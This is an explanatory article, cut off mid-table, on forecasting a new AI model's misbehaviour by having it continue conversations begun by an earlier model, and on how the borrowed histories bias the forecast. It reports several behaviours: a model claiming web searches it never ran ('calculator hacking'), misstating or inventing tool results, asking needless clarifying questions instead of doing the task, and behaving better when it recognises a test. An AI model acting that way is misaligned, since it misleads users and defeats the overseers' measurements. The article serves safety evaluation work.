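# Testing a new AI model on conversations begun by an earlier one: how the borrowed history shifts the results

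## How old conversations are used to test a new model

Deployment simulation is a way to forecast how a new AI model will behave once the public is using it. A developer takes real conversations that people had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. The developer then uses the share of bad replies to estimate how often the new model will misbehave after release.

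The main account of the method comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests it on successive models. OpenAI also uses the method regularly. It ran early versions of the method for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 and published the results in their system cards, the safety documents that accompany its releases. By September 2026 it was also applying the method to coding agents, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes 54,218 tasks from its own staff's work.

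The earlier replies in these conversations came from the old model, and the users were reacting to that model when they wrote their next messages. After release, by contrast, the new model will respond to histories that it helped to make. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the research, calls this mismatch "a major concern".

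### One conversation, cut and continued

Suppose a tenant in Ohio asks a chatbot how long a landlord may keep a deposit. The chatbot says the limit is often about thirty days and offers to look up the state's rule. The tenant accepts the offer. The chatbot then gives a figure and says it found it on a government website. This conversation has four turns, where a turn is one message from either side.

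The tester cuts this log after the third turn, the tenant's "yes, please", and discards the rest. The new model receives the three turns as if it had been in the conversation from the start, and writes its own fourth turn. It may run the search and report the result, or it may claim to have run a search when it didn't, which is one of the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI tracks. In either case, the tenant is accepting an offer that came from the earlier model, and that the new model might never have made.

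The three surviving turns are the prefix, a conversation history cut off after a user's message so that a model can write the next reply. The source model is the earlier model whose deployment produced the prefix, and the candidate model is the new one being tested. Resampling means discarding the logged reply and generating a new one from the same prefix. It is called resampling because language models choose words partly at random, so even the source model would probably phrase its fourth turn differently on a second try.

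The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is whatever chooses the actions, in this case the model. A prefix is on-policy if the replying model also wrote the earlier assistant turns, and off-policy if another model wrote them. The tenant's prefix is on-policy for the old chatbot and off-policy for the new one.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's deployment. The arrow points to the source of the prefixes, not to the newer model. For example, 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 replies to conversations that people held with GPT-5.2, the older model. In 5.4 → 5.4, GPT-5.4 replies to prefixes from its own deployment, and comparing the result with its logged production rate gives a same-model control.

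Let D_Y be the distribution of prefixes in Y's deployment, and let c be some kind of misbehaviour. Then r_c(X → Y) is the probability that X's reply shows c, averaged over prefixes drawn from D_Y. The developer wants to know r_c(X), the rate at which c occurs when X itself is deployed and the prefixes come from D_X. Those conversations do not exist before release, so deployment simulation uses r_c(X → Y) to forecast r_c(X).

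### The five steps

The testers first sample user messages from recent conversations with model Y, giving every eligible message the same chance of being drawn, and keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message. They do not seek out hard cases, because they want to measure how often problems occur, and oversampling hard cases would inflate that frequency by an unknown amount.

A uniform sample can be drawn from individual messages or from whole conversations. Sampling by message gives long conversations more weight, because a chat with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to supply a prefix as a chat with one. The forecast in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a uniform sample of whole conversations, so long and short chats count equally, and the new model rewrites the final assistant turn in each.

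Researchers at Meta cut old conversations in the same way, but they choose where to cut instead of sampling uniformly, which they consider naive. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which version of an assistant would bring users back, a commercial question rather than a safety one. A language model reads each complete logged conversation and rates every user turn by how much the next reply could change the user's progress, and by how likely a weak and a strong assistant are to respond differently. They cut the conversation at the highest-scoring turn. Greetings and trivial requests drop out, as do single-turn conversations. The resulting set distinguishes candidates better with the same number of replies, but its raw frequencies no longer describe ordinary traffic, and Li and colleagues need a further calibration step to turn score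 differences into predictions. They also note that the language model sees how each conversation continued, so it may favour turns that look important only in hindsight.

In the second step of OpenAI's procedure, testers use the candidate model to regenerate one reply per prefix, in an environment as close to production as they can make it. If the model uses tools, another language model can simulate the tool results so that an unreleased agent does not touch live systems. Because the simulation stops after one reply, it misses whatever would have developed over several more turns as the user and the new model adapted to each other. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

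Next, an automated pipeline audits the new replies for uncatalogued kinds of misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what the developer or user intended. The OpenAI study reports one such discovery, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a web search. The team ran the audit in retrospect and concluded that it would have caught this before release. The old logs did not have to contain the behaviour, since the replies under audit are the new model's. Williams and colleagues treat the result as limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is, because it covers a single, fairly common behaviour.

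In the fourth step, the testers add any new misbehaviours they have found to their list of known ones, then finalise a grader for each. A grader is a language model with fixed written instructions for deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour. The forecast is the share of replies in the simulation that the grader flags. Every rate in this line of work measures how often a grader flags replies, so a grader that is too strict or too lenient will shift it.

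In the last step, after release, the developer runs the same frozen graders on real traffic from the new model and compares the results with the predictions. Freezing the graders prevents a change in them from being mistaken for a change in the model. Williams and colleagues check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind rose or fell as predicted, and how close the predicted rates were to the real ones.

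In its main test, the team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until 21 April, so the revised forecasts were still blind to the outcome, which is what matters most for a fair test. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructed after the fact.

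### The data

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 series "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

| Deployment | Dates of the sampled conversations | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
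| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

The models in the table allow three forecasts, each of which pairs a model with its predecessor: GPT-5.1 with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.4 sample covers two weeks, starting a week after that model's release.

The data leaves out a good deal of traffic. The team used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and removed identifying information first. They excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees, and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, along with everything that came through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or the API, which other companies use to build on the models. They also excluded conversations with attached files because the pipeline could not process them. The remaining conversations are mostly ordinary text chats by individual users, and the rates describe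 that kind of use best. A separate experiment on coding agents used roughly 120,000 internal Codex sessions.

The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI disallows or treats as sensitive, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty and diligence. In Williams and colleagues' list, "lying about tools" covers misstated tool outputs and invented results, while "confirmation hacking" is asking for needless clarification instead of doing the task. One of the nine covers cases where a model's written reasoning mentions that it is in a test, which is not misconduct in itself.

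GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort, graded the conversations and labelled only the final assistant turn of each. In a simulated conversation, the source model wrote the earlier assistant turns, so counting their faults would blame the candidate for text it did not write. Those turns may still affect the candidate's reply, because they are part of the prefix it responds to.

### Measuring how wrong a forecast is

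The misbehaviour rate is the share of assistant turns that a fixed grader labels as showing a given undesired behaviour, usually expressed per 100,000 turns. For example, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol turns would violate its harassment policy.

To compare a forecast with the real rate, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the two by the smaller. The result is the factor error, which they call the "symmetric multiplicative error". For two rates r₁ and r₂ it is max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁), so a perfect forecast scores 1×. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have a factor error of 1.5×. OpenAI uses these figures to illustrate the median error across its forecasts.

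A ratio suits rates that differ so widely, because an error of 5 per 100,000 is trivial for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 turns and serious for one that occurs twice. But the factor error doesn't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. Forecasts of double the true rate and half the true rate both score 2×, though someone deciding whether to release a model would much rather have the overestimate.

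A ratio with a zero in it is useless, so before dividing, the team adds half an event to each count and one to the number of turns, a standard correction known as Jeffreys smoothing. A behaviour that never appears in 200,000 replies then has a rate of about 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. No correction helps below a certain frequency, and OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000.

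### Why developers want real prefixes

The usual alternative is a set of prompts that testers write, generate or select for their difficulty. These prompts show how a model behaves under pressure, and they are still the better tool for rare and severe dangers that a random sample would miss. However, they are a poor guide to how often failures occur. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, come from real traffic in which existing models had already failed, and the company warns that error rates on them do not represent average use. A written test also covers only the failures the test writer thought of. With real prefixes, testers can widen coverage largely by generating and checking more replies.

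Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and may behave better when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into the two kinds, it classed nearly all of the traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of simulated deployment. Real prefixes contain few of the cues that reveal a test, such as exam-style questions.

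The main practical obstacle is that the logs are private, so outside researchers have to use public collections such as WildChat, a set of volunteered ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat as a substitute for the private logs.

Even with the best logs, a forecast of this kind can fail in two ways. The first is prefix shift, where the test prefixes differ from those the candidate model will receive once deployed. This happens because another model helped write the test prefixes and because people's use of the product changes. The second is environment error, which occurs when the test runs the model differently from production, for instance with different sampling code or with tools that return unrealistic results.

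## What differs between the old model's conversations and the new model's

A conversation is a series of moves by two parties, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves. Write u₁ for the user's opening message, a₁ for the assistant's first reply, u₂ for the user's next message, and so on up to uₙ, where the tester cuts. In model Y's deployment, the chance that a conversation begins with the prefix h = (u₁, a₁, u₂, …, uₙ) is

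P_Y(h) = P_Y(u₁) × Y(a₁ | u₁) × P_Y(u₂ | u₁, a₁) × Y(a₂ | u₁, a₁, u₂) × … × P_Y(uₙ | everything before it)

The bar means "given". Y(a | …) is the probability that model Y writes the reply a at that point, and P_Y(u | …) is the probability that Y's users write the message u. Replacing Y with X gives the corresponding product for the candidate model's deployment.

The probability of the tenant's prefix has three factors, one each for the question about the deposit, the chatbot's offer to look up the state's rule, and the "yes, please". Suppose the old chatbot makes that offer in 30 per cent of such conversations and the new one in 10 per cent. If the same people ask the question, and half of those who get the offer accept it from either chatbot, the prefix will be a third as common after the new chatbot's release. This fraction is the density ratio, w(h) = D_X(h) / D_Y(h), the probability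 of a prefix under the candidate's deployment divided by its probability under the source model's.

If testers sample user messages uniformly, D_Y(h) is P_Y(h) divided by the average number of user messages in a conversation. This constant factor cancels when comparing the two models if their conversations are equally long on average. But if the new model resolves in one reply what took the old one three, the factors differ, and short prefixes will make up a larger share of the new model's traffic.

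### Where the shift comes from

The assistant's text changes because X and Y write differently. X may make fewer offers, give longer answers or make different mistakes than Y. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates this part of the shift by replaying recorded user messages and editing only the assistant's earlier turns, so it leaves out any changes the users would have made in their replies. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for assistants that call outside software during a conversation, warns that a fixed reference history may act as worked examples and inflate scores on later turns.

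Users may reply differently to the new model for two reasons. The more obvious is that they receive different text. For example, a tenant who gets the full answer at once has no offer from the assistant to accept. If users would still respond to the same text in the same way, their factors are equal in both deployments and cancel in the density ratio, leaving only the factors for the assistant and the opening message. But users may also react differently to identical text, because they trust a newer model more or have learned its habits. Their factors then do not cancel, and nobody can work out the difference from the old logs.

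Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, rely on the same cancellation for a different purpose. They train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" by having the student continue the teacher's recorded histories one step at a time, much as a candidate model writes one reply to an old conversation. Their environments are a Python interpreter and a search engine, and they assume that the response to a given action doesn't depend on which model took it. This assumption is reasonable for an interpreter but less safe when a person is responding.

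The traffic mix, meaning who comes with what task, affects conversations from the opening message. A model that is better at programming attracts programmers, who bring different conversations. The old model may have shaped this mix too, since people stop bringing tasks that it handled badly. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, describe the same feedback in a search engine, where the advertisements on one page affect what the user intends when typing the next query. To simplify their analysis, they treat each page as a separate trial, which they call an isolation assumption. They consider this assumption only partly true and recommend tracking other measures, such as user satisfaction, to check how well it holds.

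Conversations also tend to change around a release for reasons other than the new model. One is the time of year. The forecast for GPT-5.4's traffic in March used GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January. By March, Christmas has passed and American users have a tax deadline approaching. Williams and colleagues also list world events, new applications, new connections to outside services and privacy updates as things that can alter the prefixes.

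The other is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. A tester who knows the new instructions can substitute them before resampling. Leaving the old ones in place by mistake results in environment error. Even with the new instructions in place, the earlier assistant turns still come from a model that was following the old ones, which is part of the prefix shift.

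A one-message prefix is the user's opening message, written before the assistant has said anything. Its probability is P(u₁), which can differ between the two deployments only because of the traffic mix, the date or the system prompt. Each further exchange multiplies this by the probability of an assistant reply and the probability of the user's next message, so the prefix's probability can differ more between the deployments.

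Liao and colleagues measured the assistant's part of the ratio along their teacher's recorded histories and found that it shrinks as the histories get longer. The histories record steps the teacher took, which the student would usually have been less likely to take. If each earlier reply were 0.8 times as likely under the new model as under the old one, this part of the ratio would be 0.33 after five replies and 0.11 after ten. But the length of a history doesn't by itself determine how wrong a forecast will be.

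### The size of the error

Let m(h) be the probability that the candidate misbehaves when it replies to prefix h. The forecast is the average of m over the old prefixes, so r(X → Y) = E_Y[m], where E_Y means the average over prefixes drawn from D_Y. (The subscript c for the kind of misbehaviour is left out here.)

The rate on the candidate's own prefixes is the average of m over D_X. Since D_X(h) = w(h) × D_Y(h), this can be rewritten as an average over the old prefixes with each one weighted by its density ratio: r(X → X) = E_Y[w × m]. The weights themselves average 1, because adding up w(h) × D_Y(h) over all prefixes gives the total probability under D_X. It follows that

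r(X → X) − r(X → Y) = E_Y[w × m] − E_Y[w] × E_Y[m] = Cov_Y(w, m)

The error from prefix shift is therefore the covariance of w and m over the old prefixes. If the candidate misbehaves more on the prefixes that become more common, the error is positive and the forecast is too low; if it misbehaves less on them, the error is negative and the forecast is too high. If the test environment matches production exactly, r(X → X) is also the rate the developer will see after release.

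The covariance of two quantities equals their correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of each. A large shift gives w a large standard deviation, but it causes error only if the candidate's behaviour also varies from one context to another and that variation is correlated with w.

The density ratio is the same for every kind of misbehaviour, but m differs for each. One set of old conversations can therefore give a good forecast for harassment and a poor one for invented tool results. A single score for how much the prefixes have changed isn't enough to identify which forecasts to distrust.

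There is also an upper limit on the error that requires less knowledge:

|r(X → X) − r(X → Y)| ≤ TV(D_X, D_Y) × (largest m − smallest m)

TV stands for total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. The limit comes from the worst case, in which all of that share moves from contexts where the candidate misbehaves least to contexts where it misbehaves most. Liao and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their training objective, but theirs uses twice the maximum loss in place of the range and adds a term for the teacher's unreliability.

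The bound is of little use without some idea of the range of m. If 4 per cent of the probability moves and m could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the bound is 4,000 per 100,000 turns, whereas most of the misbehaviours OpenAI tracks occur fewer than 100 times per 100,000.

Nobody can evaluate w and m for every possible wording, and almost every long prefix in the logs is unique. But much of the wording probably doesn't affect whether the next reply is bad, so a tester can instead sort prefixes into kinds, such as those that contain an invented tool result and those that don't. If w and m are uncorrelated within each kind, the covariance formula still holds, with w now defined as a kind's share of the new prefixes divided by its share of the old ones.

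### Examples with numbers

Suppose that 2 per cent of the old model's conversation histories contain a tool result that the assistant made up, and that 6 per cent will once the new model writes its own. Suppose also that the new model misbehaves in 500 of every 100,000 replies after such a history, and in 50 of every 100,000 after any other.

The forecast is 0.02 × 500 + 0.98 × 50 = 59 per 100,000, and the true rate is 0.06 × 500 + 0.94 × 50 = 77. The forecast is too low by 18, or a factor of 1.3. The bound is also 18, since 4 per cent of the probability moves and the range of m is 450, and 0.04 × 450 = 18. The bound is exact here because there are only two kinds of context, so probability can only move from one to the other.

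A tripling in the rate of the behaviour is realistic. Williams and colleagues measured "lying about tools" at 65.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 206.8 for GPT-5.4. If each turn carried an independent risk at those rates, a history with ten assistant turns would include at least one such lie 0.6 per cent of the time for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. Reaching the example's 2 and 6 per cent would take about thirty assistant turns. Lies about tools probably also cluster in certain conversations, which would lower the share of histories that contain any. The example's percentages are therefore, if anything, too high for ordinary chats.

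The table varies the example. All of its figures are invented, and all rates are per 100,000 replies.

| What changes in the prefixes | Old share | New share | Rate in these contexts | Rate elsewhere | Forecast | True rate | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More invented tool results | 2% | 6% | 500 | 50 | 59 | 77 | 1.3× |
| Fewer invented tool results | 6% | 2% | 500 | 50 | 77 | 59 | 1.3× |
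| More invented tool results, with a stronger effect on the next reply | 2% | 6% | 5,000 | 50 | 149 | 347 | 2.3× |
| More accepted offers of help | 20% | 80% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1× |
| A context absent from the old logs | 0% | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 99.5 | 2× |

The forecasts in the first two rows are wrong by the same factor, the first too low and the second too high. With the original rates of 500 and 50, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of two only if the share of affected histories rose from 2 to about 15 per cent. Raising the rate after an invented result to 5,000 produces the same error with no further change in the shares. The error therefore depends as much on how strongly earlier turns influence the next reply as on how much the histories change.

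In the fourth row, the new model ends far more of its replies with an offer, and the share of prefixes containing an acceptance rises from one in five to four in five. This difference is easy to notice, but it doesn't affect a forecast for harassment if the new model is no more abusive after "yes, please" than after anything else. In that case, m is flat and the forecast is exactly right. The same shift could well make a forecast for lying about tools inaccurate, because a user who accepts an offer to look something up gives the model an opportunity to claim a search it never ran.

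### Contexts the old logs do not contain

In the table's last row, the old share is zero. The density ratio then involves dividing by zero, and the covariance formula no longer covers the whole error. Let ε be the share of the candidate's prefixes that could not have occurred in the old deployment, and let m̄ be the candidate's average misbehaviour rate in them. The error becomes

r(X → X) − r(X → Y) = Cov_Y(w, m) + ε × (m̄ − r(X → Y))

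Testers can't estimate m̄ from the old conversations, because they never had the candidate reply in the contexts it covers. As a rate, m̄ must lie between 0 and 1, but those limits are wide. If one prefix in a thousand is of a kind the old logs lack, the true rate could be higher by as much as 100 per 100,000. For comparison, the measured rate of harassment in GPT-5.4's traffic was 63.4 per 100,000.

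In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying an expert player, a near-optimal planning algorithm. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right up against one. The learner sometimes jumped too late and ended up against the obstacle, where it often stayed because its training had not covered that position. Training on more recordings of the expert did not help.

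In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 passed off arithmetic as a web search. Few if any of GPT-5's conversations already contained this behavior, so replaying them could reveal GPT-5.1 doing it for the first time in a chat, but not what it does one turn later, when the user asks where the figure came from. Old conversations also cannot show how a model uses a tool that did not exist at the time, unless something in the old requests happens to call for it. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

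Bottou and colleagues calculate separate margins of error, one for having too few observations and one for conditions that the data barely explored. More data of the same kind narrows the first margin, but only a different way of collecting data narrows the second. Another million conversations with the old model would therefore make a developer's forecast more precise, but they would contain no examples of what the old model never did.

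Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, make a similar separation for prediction models. In one example, a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job is right 70 per cent of the time there and 61 per cent of the time in Maryland. They divide such a drop into three parts, caused by difficult but familiar cases becoming more common, the same inputs leading to different outcomes, and inputs that were rare or absent in the original data. To do this, they train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and make the comparison mainly on cases it cannot confidently assign to either.

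In deployment simulation, "the same inputs with different outcomes" corresponds to environment error, and the other two parts are both prefix shift. Reweighting the old conversations can help with familiar cases, but unfamiliar ones need new data. The method needs some data from the new setting, so a developer can apply it in full only after the candidate model has had its own conversations.

Long transcripts make it hard to decide which contexts count as missing. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017), a statistical paper on comparing treated and untreated groups, points out that the more an analyst records about each subject, the closer those records come to revealing the subject's group. A transcript is so detailed that a favourite phrase or a habit of using bullet points might be enough to identify the model that wrote it, and a classifier might separate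 two sets of conversations almost perfectly. That separation is harmless if the candidate's misbehaviour doesn't depend on these habits. Only contexts that change what the candidate does next matter, and finding them takes judgement about the behaviour as well as a comparison of texts.

### Earlier forms of the problem

This problem was known earlier in imitation learning, where machines are trained to copy experts. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a learner's own actions determine the situations it will face, so its training and test data don't come from the same source, as is usually assumed. They showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

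Suppose a learner errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. Over T steps, it has up to T chances to make a first mistake, which may take it somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, adding up to T more errors. The expected total can therefore reach about T²ε instead of Tε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is about 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

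Ross and colleagues' solution, DAgger, was to let the learner play, ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner got into, and add the answers to the training data. In a kart-racing game, a learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, while one trained with DAgger had stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a handwriting task, where the learner read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue, DAgger raised accuracy only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent. Ross and colleagues note that the learner's own output was a small part of the input in that task, since most of it was the image of the next letter. By the same logic, a chat where the user pastes in a long document and asks one question about it should cause less trouble than a chat where the assistant has written most of the text.

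Deployment simulation differs from imitation learning in two ways. An imitation learner tends to end up in worse situations than a competent expert does, so testing it on the expert's situations makes it look better than it is. In deployment simulation, the source model of the chat log is not an expert, and if it made more mistakes than the candidate does, its histories may be worse than the ones the candidate will write. The forecast may then be too high. The quadratic growth in errors also does not carry over directly, because the simulation scores a single reply per prefix and any accumulated errors enter through the difference between D_X and D_Y.

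The idea of holding the past fixed while changing the model also comes from online advertising, and Williams and colleagues cite Bottou and colleagues as a precedent. Working on Microsoft's search engine Bing, Bottou and colleagues asked how the system would have performed if another model had been in place when the data was collected. They wrote the probability of everything that happens on a results page as a product of factors, much like the product for a conversation. Changing the model replaces one factor and leaves the rest alone. One can therefore estimate the effect by reweighting the old records by the ratio of the new factor to the old, since the other factors cancel.

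They tried this on 22 million results pages, randomly raising or lowering the minimum scores that advertisements needed to reach the prominent positions on each page. From these records they estimated what would happen if the thresholds were about 18 per cent lower, and the estimates closely matched the results from a separate set of pages on which they had made that change. The randomness was essential because it ensured that the records already contained pages like those they wanted to know about. Their margins of error grew sharply for thresholds outside the range they had tried.

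Bottou and colleagues also explain that replaying old data through a new model without reweighting it is enough only when the tester knows every step from the thing changed to the thing measured. Deployment simulation meets this condition for a single reply, since the tester can run the candidate and then the grader, but not for a whole conversation, where a person writes four messages between the candidate's first reply and its fifth. Bottou and colleagues faced the same gap with advertisements, because they had no adequate description of how users decide what to click.

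## How earlier assistant turns affect the next reply

The examples in the previous section assumed that a model misbehaves ten times as often after an invented tool result as after anything else. Researchers can measure real effects of this kind by altering only the assistant's turns in a conversation and having a model write the next reply. Most of these experiments score the reply for accuracy or quality, so they show how much a model depends on its history but don't directly measure how often it will lie or harass someone.

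The direction of a history's effect matters as much as its size. Suppose the candidate misbehaves at rate b after an ordinary history and at rate b + k after a history with a particular fault. If a share s_Y of the old model's histories contain the fault, the forecast is b + k × s_Y. After release the share becomes s_X, so the true rate exceeds the forecast by k × (s_X − s_Y), which is the covariance formula applied to two kinds of history.

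If k is positive, the fault makes further misbehaviour more likely, and the old histories pull the forecast towards the old model's behaviour. The forecast is then too low if the new model commits the fault more often than the old one did, and too high if less often. If k is negative, perhaps because the new model detects the fault and responds more carefully, both errors reverse and the forecast moves away from the old model's behaviour.

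A negative k usually matters less, because a rate can't fall below zero. In the earlier example, k was +450 per 100,000 and the forecast was wrong by 18. If the candidate instead never misbehaved after an invented tool result, k would be −50 and the forecast would be wrong by only 2.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simple task repeated over many turns. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that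 total was wrong, so an inherited mistake did not by itself lower the score.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. This was true even of large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, so the length of the conversation did not cause their decline. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn largely by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a run of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

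The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for getting the task right, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may process each turn separately, and their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

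This is somewhat reassuring for OpenAI's forecasts, which concern models that reason. But in the adding task, the dictionary and the user's messages contain everything needed to redo the sum. In the tenant's conversation, by contrast, if the old chatbot said it had found a figure on a government website, the candidate can't tell from the text whether it did. It can only search again, accept the claim or question it.

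Early guesses seem to harm later replies in a similar way. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examined simulated conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. Every model did better on average in conversations where it waited longer before attempting an answer. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and its later replies may build on those guesses. This comparison alone can't establish the cause, since the conversations in which a model answers early may differ in other ways.

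Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested the explanation by removing the assistant's earlier replies from 103 maths problems presented in this way, and accuracy partly recovered. Among the conversations that improved, they found cases where the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through to a wrong answer, and one where faulty reasoning had persisted over several turns until the model declared the problem impossible.

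Language researchers already knew this imitation-learning problem at the level of single words and call it "exposure bias". Sinha and colleagues cite a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and others to use reinforcement learning to train models to recover from their own mistakes.

### Copying from earlier replies

Huang and colleagues also studied real chats, using a set-up very close to deployment simulation. They took WildChat conversations between people and GPT-4 models, kept the original histories, and had GPT-5.2 write new replies. They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag replies that wrongly carried something over from an earlier assistant turn. It flagged 104 of 729 replies (14.3 per cent), with at least one in 59 of the 150 conversations.

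In 39 cases, the most common type, the model stuck to the content or approach of an earlier reply although the user had asked for something else. Another 30 replies reused code that was wrong or in the wrong programming language, and 27 repeated a false claim. In one conversation, the user asked to switch to a different method of plotting data, and the model kept a setting from the old method, which caused a bug.

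This kind of copying makes k positive. If GPT-5.2 repeats a false fact that GPT-4 introduced, a grader will count the error against GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 might never have made the claim in a conversation of its own. The 14.3 per cent figure is not a rate for ordinary traffic, because Huang and colleagues chose conversations with five to ten exchanges on subjects such as coding, science and creative writing, where more can carry over into later messages.

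To check that length alone did not cause the problems, a control test replaced the assistant's turns with unrelated Wikipedia text or random computer code of the same length. None of the 96 cases in the three most common categories recurred. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false fact can't carry over from a history that no longer contains it. Some of the 96 might also have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had tried again with the original history.

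Huang and colleagues classed 36.4 per cent of later user messages as new requests that a model could answer without any history. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often produced answers that a GPT-5 judge rated at least as highly as those written with the full history. In much ordinary use, then, it may make little difference which model wrote the earlier replies.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li and colleagues replaced every earlier assistant reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations, covering six kinds of task and five models. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some kinds of task changed much more. Scores rose by 0.223 in tasks where the model had to call software functions, and fell by 0.133 in programming tasks, where the earlier code was often useful. Among tasks scored as pass or fail, the edit turned 303 of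 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

A forecast is also an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. This is less likely when a misbehaviour occurs mostly in one kind of task. For instance, false claims of having searched arise mainly where the model has search tools, so harmless effects in creative writing won't offset an error there.

Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. On average, 57.6 per cent of the replacements in a conversation left the final score unchanged, 31.5 per cent raised it and 10.8 per cent lowered it. The distance between the replaced reply and the end of the conversation made almost no difference. A tester who rewrote only the last assistant turn of each old conversation could therefore miss an earlier turn that affected the result.

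Some of these differences are noise. When the researchers reran the strongest edit from each of 60 conversations twice, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times, even with the models on their least random setting. For Qwen3-14B, they also regenerated 40 conversations without edits. Single-turn edits still raised the score by an average of 0.085 over these unedited reruns, so chance does not explain the whole effect.

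Replacing a full reply with "Acknowledged" changes the conversation more than replacing it with another capable model's reply. These experiments show that earlier assistant turns can affect the next reply, but using another model's replies probably has a smaller effect than the experiments found.

### Swapping one model's turns for another's

A closer test is to have one model start a conversation and another finish it. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, did this with every pairing of nine models. One model wrote all the assistant turns except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote all the assistant turns. The user's messages were the same in both, so differences in how users react did not affect the comparison.

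The experiment used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers a series of questions about a passage, and its score depends on how many words its last answer shares with a reference answer. In Multi-IF, the user adds requirements over three turns, such as keywords or a length limit, and the conversation passes only if the model meets all of them. The table shows some of the score changes in percentage points.

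| Model writing the last reply | Model that wrote the earlier turns | Change on CoQA | Change on Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | +0.7 | −4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 nano | 0.0 | −2.5 |
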